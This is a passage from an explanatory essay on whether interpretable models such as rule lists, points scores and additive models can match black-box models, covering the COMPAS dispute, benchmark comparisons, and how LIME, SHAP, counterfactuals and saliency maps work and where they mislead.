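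The COMPAS dispute is an awkward test of Rudin's argument because it is better evidence against secrecy than against post hoc explanation. COMPAS is secret but, by her own account, probably not complicated. ProPublica had only some of the inputs and could not run the formula, so it had to guess what the formula was. A bank that explains its own model has all the inputs and can run the model as often as it likes.

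### Three rules instead

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. A computer found these rules by searching for the list that best balanced accuracy against length. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County, and Rudin adds that the two have similar rates of false positives and of false negatives. That standard is modest, since COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65 percent, in ProPublica's figures when medium and high scores are treated as predictions of reoffending.

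Anyone who reads the rules can see what is wrong with them. A 23-year-old man with two previous offences counts as a risk until he turns 24. A 19-year-old man with a clean record counts as a risk, but a 19-year-old woman with the same record does not. Rudin considers it an advantage that these flaws are visible, because people can argue about a rule they can read. She and her colleagues don't recommend using the rules in court. Angelino and colleagues warn that such models are unsuitable for making policy, partly because they don't account for the different harms of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone.

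The comparison also favours the rules somewhat, because the computer learned them from Broward County data and the researchers tested them on other defendants from the same county, whereas Northpointe did not build COMPAS from that dataset. equivant made a similar complaint in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that a different short model needed testing on an outside sample. The data also has problems. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year datasets, and Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It’s COMPASlicated*, warn that researchers often use this data to show off an algorithm without considering how criminal justice works. The result still undermines the assumption that predicting arrests in Broward County requires a secret formula, but it doesn't show that the same three rules would work in Wisconsin.

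### Mistakes on the form

Rudin argues that long questionnaires invite typing errors. She says COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each of 130 items wrongly 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

That calculation uses too many inputs. According to equivant, most of the 137 items on the questionnaire concern a person's needs, and the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin, Wang and Coker conceded in their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. About 23 percent of forms would contain an error with 26 inputs, and about 6 percent with six. The company may have reached six by counting each group of related answers as one input. If so, 23 percent is more realistic,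 because an error in any answer can still change the score. The three rules need only age, sex and the number of previous offences, so about 3 percent of forms would contain an error.

Rudin assumed the 1 percent figure rather than measuring it, and many errors would not change the decision, but some do matter. Glenn Rodríguez noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after the authorities had refused him parole. Without the formula, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score, and the refusal stood. Errors can also affect simple public scores. In California, someone entered too short a criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant went free before his trial and murdered a bystander. A short formula gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes and makes the mistakes easier to trace, but someone still has to check for them.

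### Adding facts that the score leaves out

A judge usually knows things that are not in the database. For instance, COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current charge, so a man in ProPublica's data who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier record got the lowest score. Judges are supposed to add the charge to the assessment themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

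Even a judge who knows what a COMPAS score leaves out can't tell how much to adjust for it. If she could see that each previous offence adds one point, she could ask whether a defendant's having just joined a drug treatment programme should offset one offence or two. With COMPAS she sees only the total. Rudin and colleagues think this leaves her with two bad options. She can ignore the score and rely on her own judgement, which is also hard to inspect, or she can more or less follow the score, in which case it determines her decision even though it is supposed to be advisory. They discuss a 2016 case, Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS and stressed that judges were free to disregard it.

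Part of this problem has an easier solution than replacing the model. From a plain list of inputs, the judge could see that the current charge is missing, even if the model were a black box. Working out how much weight to give the charge is harder, and a points score helps with that. But she can't use a points score to work out how much weight to give the treatment programme if the data never recorded one.

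### The profit in secrecy

Rudin argues that even if three rules predict as well as COMPAS, courts pay for COMPAS because nobody has a business reason to sell the rules. A company can charge for a licence or for each prediction only while customers cannot do the calculation themselves. She adds that the company doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes. A typing error in an overcomplicated form may keep someone in prison for extra years, but the firm that designed the form loses nothing and has little reason to simplify it.

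The usual defence of secrecy is that it pays for research, and Rudin partly accepts this. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin grants that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish its model. For criminal justice, she and her colleagues reply that academics will build equally good models for free. That is plausible where the records are public, as in Broward County, but less so where a company has to pay for years of data collection. A patent might offer a compromise, since it protects a published invention. In 2020, Rudin and her colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public this way.

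Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin responds that if a score measures the right thing, people can raise it only by actually improving, so a better credit score should mean a more reliable borrower. This is in tension with her remark in the same paper that the inputs to a purely predictive model need not cause the outcome. Under SCHUFA's published points, someone could take out a credit card, never use it and gain points every few years without becoming better at paying bills. Designers can choose inputs that are harder to exploit, but that choice matters more when the score is published.

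### How Rudin has refined the argument

In 2019 Rudin said that interpretable models usually match black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and previous offences. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she made the condition more precise, limiting the claim mainly to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two defendants of the same age and with the same record may behave differently after release, and no model that uses only age and record can be right about both. She argues that when noise makes many different models about equally good, some of them are likely to be simple.

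A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate tasks of this kind, including computer vision and language. Her argument therefore applies most directly to bail, lending and many medical forecasts. It applies less to detecting cracked tablets with a factory camera, which seems closer to recognising chairs.

In an April 2026 lecture, Rudin still saw no justification for defaulting to black boxes where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models do as well, according to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026). One of her examples was a black box that predicted breast cancer from mammograms. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and built a much simpler model around those differences that performed nearly as well. The example supports replacing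 black boxes, but it also shows that researchers can learn something true and useful by studying one.

In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin said that black boxes are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan. She also said "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for them. A hospital that wants to use a language model for a serious decision therefore has no interpretable version to switch to. It would have to use a different kind of model or leave the decision to people.

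There is also a counterexample to the claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every pair of cases correctly and 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictors built from explanations of the black box did almost as well as the black box itself. On that evidence, an organisation could keep the more accurate model and lose little by explaining it afterwards. Rudin could still object that a predictor built from explanations may give the right answers while relying on different features from the model.

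## Can an interpretable model be as accurate as a black box?

A gap of 0.017 may not be typical. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart in a call for proposals on which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Rudin complains that neither axis had units and that the chart wasn't based on data. Researchers have since compared many models on the same datasets, and the gap in accuracy varies a great deal with what the models predict. It also varies with the interpretable model they try, because the term covers anything from three rules to several dozen curves.

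### Rule lists and decision trees

The three rules that Rudin sets against COMPAS came from CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists. CORELS looks for the rule list f that makes this total as small as possible:

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

The training cases are past cases with known outcomes, and λ (lambda) is a penalty the designer sets for each rule. Other programs minimise the same total for decision trees, counting the tree's end points instead of rules.

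Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 34 percent of the cases wrong. Its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that lowers the error to 33.5 percent would raise the total to 0.375, so CORELS leaves it out. To be included, an extra rule has to cut the training error by more than one percentage point. In a dataset of 7,000 people, it would have to correct over 70 more mistakes than it introduces.

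Finding the smallest total is hard because there are so many possible lists. With 200 possible conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20", there are about 300 billion ways to pick five and put them in order. CORELS avoids trying them all by checking the beginnings of lists. Suppose the best total so far is 0.37, and CORELS reaches a beginning of two rules that already get 36 percent of all cases wrong. Later rules apply only to cases that those two did not catch, so they can't correct these mistakes. Every list with this beginning therefore has a total of at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38, and CORELS can discard them all after one calculation.

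Angelino and colleagues use two further shortcuts. First, each rule must catch enough cases, because a rule that applies to fewer than 1 percent of them cannot cut the error by 1 percentage point. Second, if two beginnings catch the same cases, for instance because they contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS continues only with the more accurate one. Once it has explored or discarded every beginning, the best list it has found must be the best possible. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that the order in which CORELS explores the beginnings can change how long the search takes, but not the total it arrives at. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that no other list was better.

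The proof helps explain why a model predicts badly. Older programs, such as CART from 1984, add whichever condition helps most at each step and later remove some. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do as well. If a CART tree predicts badly, the search may have been poor or there may be no small tree that predicts well, but the proof from CORELS rules out a poor search.

But the proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new people. The penalty for each added rule also puts small groups at a disadvantage. With λ at 0.01, a rule that applies to fewer than one patient in 100 will be left out, even if it is right about every one of them. A hospital worried about a rare reaction to a drug would have to lower λ and accept a longer list, or count mistakes about that reaction more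 heavily. The search also takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

### Points scores

Experts have built points scores like SCHUFA's by hand for about a century. One from 1928 used whether a prisoner was a "recent immigrant" to help predict whether he would break parole. Prejudice in a points score is at least visible to anyone who reads it.

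The obvious way to build one from data is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights to whole numbers, but this can lose a lot. If three facts each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns all three into zero, and someone to whom all three apply loses 1.2 from the sum. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin developed with Berk Ustun, searches for the best whole numbers directly. It allows each fact between −10 and 10 points and minimises

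(average of log(1 + e^(−m)) over the training cases) + λ × (number of facts with points)

Here m is the person's total if the predicted event happened, and the total with its sign reversed if it did not. Someone with 2 points adds about 0.13 to the sum used to calculate the average if they were arrested and about 2.13 if they were not, so confident mistakes add the most.

With ten facts, there are about 17 trillion (21^10) ways to assign the points. RiskSLIM replaces the curved penalty with straight-line approximations, which are easier to solve, and tightens them until it can rule out the remaining combinations. This takes a few minutes with a moderate number of facts. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before he used RiskSLIM on a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD.

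The main weakness of a points score is that each fact adds the same number of points regardless of the other facts. If a drug is dangerous only for patients with kidney disease, the score can't reflect that by giving points for the drug and points for the disease, unless the designer thinks to add the combination as a separate fact.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each fixed number of points with a curve:

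y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each curve f shows how one input raises or lowers the result. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, and a GAM can turn its sum into a probability as logistic regression does. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, which builds each curve from many small decision trees that use only that curve's input. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs, such as the drug and the kidney disease. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM gives exact explanations of single predictions, because each prediction is the sum of the contributions. *FlagGAM* (2026) builds the contributions from rules instead, since flexible curves can be hard to follow.

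An additive model does poorly when three or more inputs matter only in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that such models will lose accuracy where these combinations dominate, though it describes them as competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. In an extreme case, there are eight random yes-or-no inputs, and the outcome is "yes" whenever an odd number of them are "yes". No single input or pair of inputs carries any information about the outcome, so an EBM can only guess. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, uses this problem as a test, and only three of the models in the report solved it. But the rule fits into one sentence, and a person could follow a model that used it, so the EBM fails because it is additive, not because it has to be interpretable.

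EBMs can also be harder to read than their reputation suggests. A model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and up to 190 pairs, each pair shown as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these maps are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a smooth, lopsided hump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as an ordinary GAM and came close to models with unrestricted pairs. This suggests that an auditor can have much simpler plots with little loss of accuracy, although six datasets are not many.

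### Prototypes and concepts for images

None of these models works well on raw photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks, which imitate how a birdwatcher justifies an identification. During training, the network picks out parts of images as typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. In Rudin's example, the network recognises a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat, feathers and belly to prototypes from other photographs. These similarities determine the network's answer, and the networks were approximately as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

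Prototype networks are harder to train, and part of their calculation remains opaque. The user can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not whether it did so because of colour, texture or lighting. The network learns its own measure of similarity, which may differ from a birdwatcher's. A prototype network shows more than a saliency map does because it shows a comparison, but Rudin's complaint about missing detail still partly applies.

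A concept-based network first estimates features that people have named, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then combines them in a simple formula. Experts have to label those features in the training images, which is expensive, and the step from the pixels to "curved beak" is still a black box. The estimates may also contain other information. If the network gives slightly different values for "curved beak" depending on the background, the formula can use the background without anybody noticing.

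### Why a simple accurate model might exist

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one, to explain why she has found interpretable models in different areas. Her explanation doesn't assume that nature is simple in all of them, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* is the lowest error in the class, the set consists of all models with L(f) ≤ L* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

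Rudin argues that when data is limited, many quite different models often fit it almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied enough, she argues, it probably contains some that simpler functions can approximate, and those functions will be nearly as accurate. As evidence that large sets are common, she points out that random forests, neural networks and other very different methods often do about equally well on the same data.

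A Rashomon set may contain a million slightly different neural networks and no short rule list. The set is also likely to be small when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as in a physical experiment, because the data then rules out most models. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take too long.

For some kinds of model, researchers can count the models in the Rashomon set directly. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list in the set. An organisation can then see how much choice it has among rule lists, but not whether any of them is as accurate as a black box, since they could all be equally inaccurate.

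Having many good models also creates a problem. Critics call methods like CORELS and CART unstable if a small change in the data produces a completely different model. Rudin considers this an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense. A loan applicant might object, because two equally accurate models can disagree about her application, and the bank's choice of model then determines whether she gets the loan.

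### Tests on tables of data

Rudin warns that published comparisons exaggerate the differences between methods. Journals often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to choose favourable datasets and to spend more effort tuning their own method than tuning its rivals.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept 51, rejecting most of the others because they were duplicates, very small, not real prediction tasks or not originally tables. They tested sixteen kinds of model, including EBMs, and tried about 200 settings for most of them. Several of the researchers had helped to develop competing models, but the EBM's developers chose the range of settings for it. A few of the EBM's training runs also exceeded the one-hour limit, which helped it slightly.

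On average the EBM was less accurate than the leading model, a neural network called RealMLP. After tuning, with the best settings blended together, the EBM had a rating of 1,292 and RealMLP had 1,569. A gap of that size means RealMLP should beat the EBM on about five datasets in six. Switching to the best model for each dataset would reduce error by an average of 14.4 percent for a user of the EBM, 6.4 percent for a user of RealMLP and 30.6 percent for a user of linear models. The ratings also support Rudin's point about tuning. With default settings RealMLP was only 44 points ahead of the EBM, and tuning and blending then raised RealMLP's rating by 323 points.

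The problems behind the average fall into two very different groups. The table below compares the EBM with the best other single model on eleven of the datasets from Erickson and colleagues, using the best result for each model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the table gives AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair correctly, for instance by giving a borrower who defaulted a higher risk than one who repaid. For quantities, it gives the typical size of the error, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of the EBM's error the other model avoids, counting wrongly ranked pairs as errors.

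| What the model predicts | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best other model | Error avoided | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance costs | Error | 6,083 | 4,499 | 4,508 | None | Absent |
| Default on home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% | Absent or tiny |
| Serious payment problems | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 1% | Absent or tiny |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 2% | Absent or tiny |
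| Hospital readmission with diabetes | AUC | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 2% | Absent or tiny |
| Strength of concrete | Error | 8.150 | 4.371 | 4.118 | 6% | Small |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 23% | Large |
| A measure of protein structure | Error | 5.142 | 4.226 | 2.912 | 31% | Large |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 | 44% | Large |
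| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 | 47% | Large |
| Contamination in hazelnut spread | AUC | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 67% | Large |

The comparison slightly favours the rivals, because the best of fourteen models will sometimes win by luck. For the four "absent or tiny" rows, the gap is about as large as the variation between test runs, or smaller. This fits an earlier result that Rudin cites. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO invited researchers to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. Interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

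The results for wing noise and proteins also fit Rudin's argument. The inputs largely determine the outcome in both, so she would not expect many good models. But randomness in the outcome does not explain every result. Whether a driver accepts a coupon is a human choice that nobody can predict perfectly, yet the gap between the EBM and its rival is large. The weather, the passengers and the type of shop seem to matter in combinations that an EBM misses. The coupon dataset comes from a paper on interpretable rules that Rudin co-wrote. The bankruptcy figures do not fit a simple division between finance and physics. On the contaminated spread data, which come from a factory problem, the rival ranks 8 pairs in 1,000 wrongly and the EBM ranks 24.

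Large gaps in accuracy sometimes result from quirks in the dataset. On a dataset about health risks in pregnancy, the EBM did much worse than the best model, but it also did worse than a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, even though that method came last on the benchmark overall. This suggests that the dataset contains many nearly identical records, so a model can do well by memorizing them.

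An EBM is also only one kind of interpretable model, so these gaps do not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability in general. An engineer might predict wing noise better with a physical formula that anyone in the field can read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that the EBM and a method that searches for formulas were the most accurate interpretable options for predicting quantities. But EBMs are among the less readable interpretable models, and TabArena did not test short rule lists or points scores. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists matched random forests on several datasets. Random forests were a respectable standard in 2017 but are less so now, since TabArena rated even tuned and blended ones below the EBM.

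A bank or hospital should also look beyond AUC, which summarizes a model's performance across all possible cut-off points. Two models with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers at the one cut-off a hospital uses.

### Models trained on artificial tables

Since TabArena appeared, tabular foundation models, of which the TabPFN line is the best known, have widened black boxes' accuracy lead over interpretable models. Developers train a large neural network once, usually on artificial tables that a program generates from random networks of causes and effects. A user then gives the model a real table with some outcomes missing, and the model predicts them without further training. According to *Seldon TFM family*, models of this type led the TabArena rankings by 16 November 2026, ahead of tuned tree ensembles.

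Tabular foundation models are typically moderately more accurate than boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) reports an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored an average of 0.854 over 49 datasets, while the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.828, a difference of 0.026 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). Neither comparison includes an EBM. But tuned boosted trees already beat EBMs on average, so the average gap between the best black box and the best interpretable model has probably grown since 2025.

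The advantage is less consistent on hospital data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a small diabetes dataset (0.842 vs. 0.828) and a heart disease dataset (0.901 vs. 0.885), but both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It scored clearly lower on two large collections of intensive care records, MIMIC (0.792 vs. 0.819) and eICU (0.759 vs. 0.792). A hospital therefore cannot assume that the newest black box is the most accurate model for its patients.

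These models are also very hard to interpret. The larger of the two Seldon models with published weights has 213 million parameters, and its prediction for one applicant depends on all the past applicants in the table. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some recognisable structure inside TabPFN but says researchers still understand very little about how such models compute their answers.

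In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) made the last step visible by having the model predict with a weighted average of past outcomes. Their model was about as accurate as existing tabular foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see that the prediction for OQ rested mainly on, say, 30 earlier customers, five of whom had defaulted, but not why the network rated those customers as similar to OQ, which is the same problem as with the sparrow's throat.

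### When the data matters more than the algorithm

All these benchmarks give every model the same fixed table. Rudin thinks this misses the main benefit of an interpretable model, which is that people can see what is wrong with the data and fix it.

She bases this on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. Her team had free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Performance improved significantly when the team read the models, noticed mistakes and false assumptions about how the data had been produced, and prepared the data again. The most accurate final models were small and had meaningful inputs.

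That is good evidence that cleaning the data can matter more than choosing an algorithm. It is weaker evidence against black boxes, because a team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. Doing so would apparently have improved accuracy little in New York, but it might improve it a lot for the hazelnut spread. Rudin herself accepts using black boxes to find out how accurate a model can be.

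In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, ten kinds of model had AUCs between 0.891 and 0.893, about the level that dozens of earlier studies had reported. But two of the inputs were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which people often get because of a heart attack. A screening programme looking for undetected cases would not have that information.

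Without those two misleading inputs, every model's score fell by about 0.05. The best model, a tabular foundation model called TabICL, scored 0.8440, the EBM 0.8430 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The 0.05 drop was about fifty times the gap between TabICL and the EBM. Before the tests, the researchers had decided to treat any shortfall under 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM stayed within that margin against all nine other models. The EBM also took 0.1 seconds to score about 88,000 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

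Being readable did not make the EBM fairer. At the chosen cut-off, it detected 89.0 percent of men's heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of women's, and XGBoost had nearly the same gap. The researchers almost closed the EBM's gap by editing its curves and adjusting its starting value for each sex. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and this can also be done with XGBoost.

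### Images, free text and language models

Interpretable models work best on tables, because someone has already chosen meaningful columns. With images, sound and free text, most of the difficulty is in finding meaningful features, which neural networks do far better than any short set of rules.

For sorting pictures into known classes, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may still be small if people accept a prototype network as interpretable. A factory inspector could see that the network flagged a tablet because a line on it resembled a known crack, and she could compare the two pictures. If she also needs to know how the network measured the resemblance, there is no known model that would show her this and be equally accurate.

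A simple model can sort short texts by counting words and giving each word points, but it ignores word order. "Fever but no cough" and "cough but no fever" contain the same words, so they would get the same score. A hospital that insisted on using such a model to sort notes like these would lose the information in the word order, which any reader uses.

The gap between black-box and interpretable models is largest for language models that answer open questions, summarise records or write reports. Rudin concedes that these have no interpretable counterpart, so there is no interpretable model to compare their accuracy with. For example, a points score that predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital cannot write a discharge letter.

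An organisation can sometimes combine a black box with an interpretable model. A language model could read a doctor's notes and fill in a table with entries such as "smoker" or "previous stroke", and a points score could then calculate the risk. Only the calculation would be interpretable, but a doctor could still compare each entry with the original note, which is easier than checking a risk estimate that came straight from the text. Checking every entry would use up some of the time that the language model had saved.

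## Do explanations computed after the fact show what the model did?

An organisation that keeps a black-box model usually explains the model's decisions with LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals or saliency maps (regulators of drug manufacturing mention the first two by name). Each method computes a definite property of the model, but readers often take the explanation to mean something else.

### How LIME works

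LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a model that sorts posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain why the model put one post under atheism, LIME

1. lists parts of the input that a person would recognise, here the words in the post;
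2. makes many copies of the post, each with some words deleted at random;
3. runs the black box on every copy and records the probability of "atheism";
4. gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance;
5. picks a few words and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from which of those words are present.

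The regression's coefficients are the explanation. In 2016, a laptop could compute one from 5,000 copies in under three seconds for a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees.

Someone has to choose σ, how many words to include, and how to make the copies, which also differ from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* warned in 2019 that these sources of uncertainty affect whether anyone should believe the result. If the black box changes direction sharply even close to the case, there may also be no good straight-line imitation of it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing the user a measure of how well the regression fits the copies.

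### How SHAP shares out the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected output. Because the order matters, SHAP averages over every possible order. The credit for input i is

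φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output expected when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so KernelSHAP, a version that works with any model, evaluates only a sample of them and obtains the credits from a weighted regression much like LIME's.

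Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of sharing the credit that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the output and the average, a missing input must get no credit, and an input must never lose credit when its contribution grows. But the proof applies only once someone has defined v(S). If a model needs a payment record to run, SHAP can't leave it out and has to substitute records from other people. There are two standard ways to choose those people.

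Suppose a bank's model outputs 1, for refusal, if an applicant has missed a payment, and 0 otherwise. Each applicant's file also records whether they have moved house, which the model ignores. In the bank's data, half of the applicants have done both and the other half have done neither, so the average output is 0.5. An applicant who has done both gets a 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is the amount to divide between the two facts.

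The interventional version fills in unknown values using all applicants. If the only known fact is that she moved, the expected output is 0.5, because half of all applicants missed a payment. The conditional version uses only applicants who resemble her on the known values. Everyone who moved also missed a payment, so the expected output is 1.

| What is known about her | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
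|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| House move | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, the missed payment raises the output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and the house move never changes it, so their credits are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever fact comes first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. A bank that used the conditional version would tell her that moving house had counted against her as much as missing a payment.

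The arithmetic comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They argue for the interventional version because an explanation of a model should show what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, however those inputs are related in the world. In their view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP conditionally but mostly calculated the right thing. To make the calculation easier, Lundberg and Lee treated the inputs as independent, which produces the interventional version.

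*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious difficulties with both the interventional and conditional versions. The interventional version has to run the bank's model on people who moved house without missing a payment. No such people appear in the data, so a complicated model's output for them may be an accident of training. The conditional version needs a second model of how the inputs relate to one another. But it can help an auditor who suspects that payment records stand in for ethnicity, because it can assign importance to ethnicity even if the bank's model doesn't use it as an input.

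For notices to refused American borrowers, Regulation B settles which of the two versions of SHAP to use, because it rules out citing an input the model never used. A bank whose documentation says only "we use SHAP" hasn't disclosed which version it uses. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. They note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, which facts about borrowers rarely are.

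### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A program that looks for counterfactuals searches for the file nearest to the applicant's that would get a different decision. It needs a measure of distance and a list of inputs it may change. Suppose OQ would have got the loan if she had owed 5,000 euros less or had been in her job two years longer. To compare euros with years, the program might divide each change by how much that input usually varies between applicants. If debts vary by 10,000 euros and time in a job by five years, the changes are 0.5 and 0.4, so the program reports the extra two years in the job, the smaller change. If debts vary by 15,000 euros instead, the change in debt is only 0.33, and the program reports the lower debt.

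The bank can confirm either statement by running the model once on the changed file, whereas LIME and SHAP have no check that simple. But Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) point out in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* that DiCE, a popular program that searches for several different counterfactuals together, starts at random points, so its suggestions change between runs. They add that such methods depend on assumptions about which inputs can change independently. If a program assumes that age and time in a job are independent, it may give someone the impossible advice to spend two more years in her job while staying the same age.

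Saliency maps are used to explain how a network classifies pictures. The simplest kind calculates, for every pixel, how much the network's score for "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly, and shows pixels with larger values as brighter. Other methods adapt the calculation of these values, which are called gradients. Integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

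### Testing the maps on ruined networks

Saliency maps often look convincing because they tend to outline the object in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

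The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, as they should. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the bird was still visible. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map that outlines the tablet a factory inspector is checking may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph rather than how the model judged the tablet.

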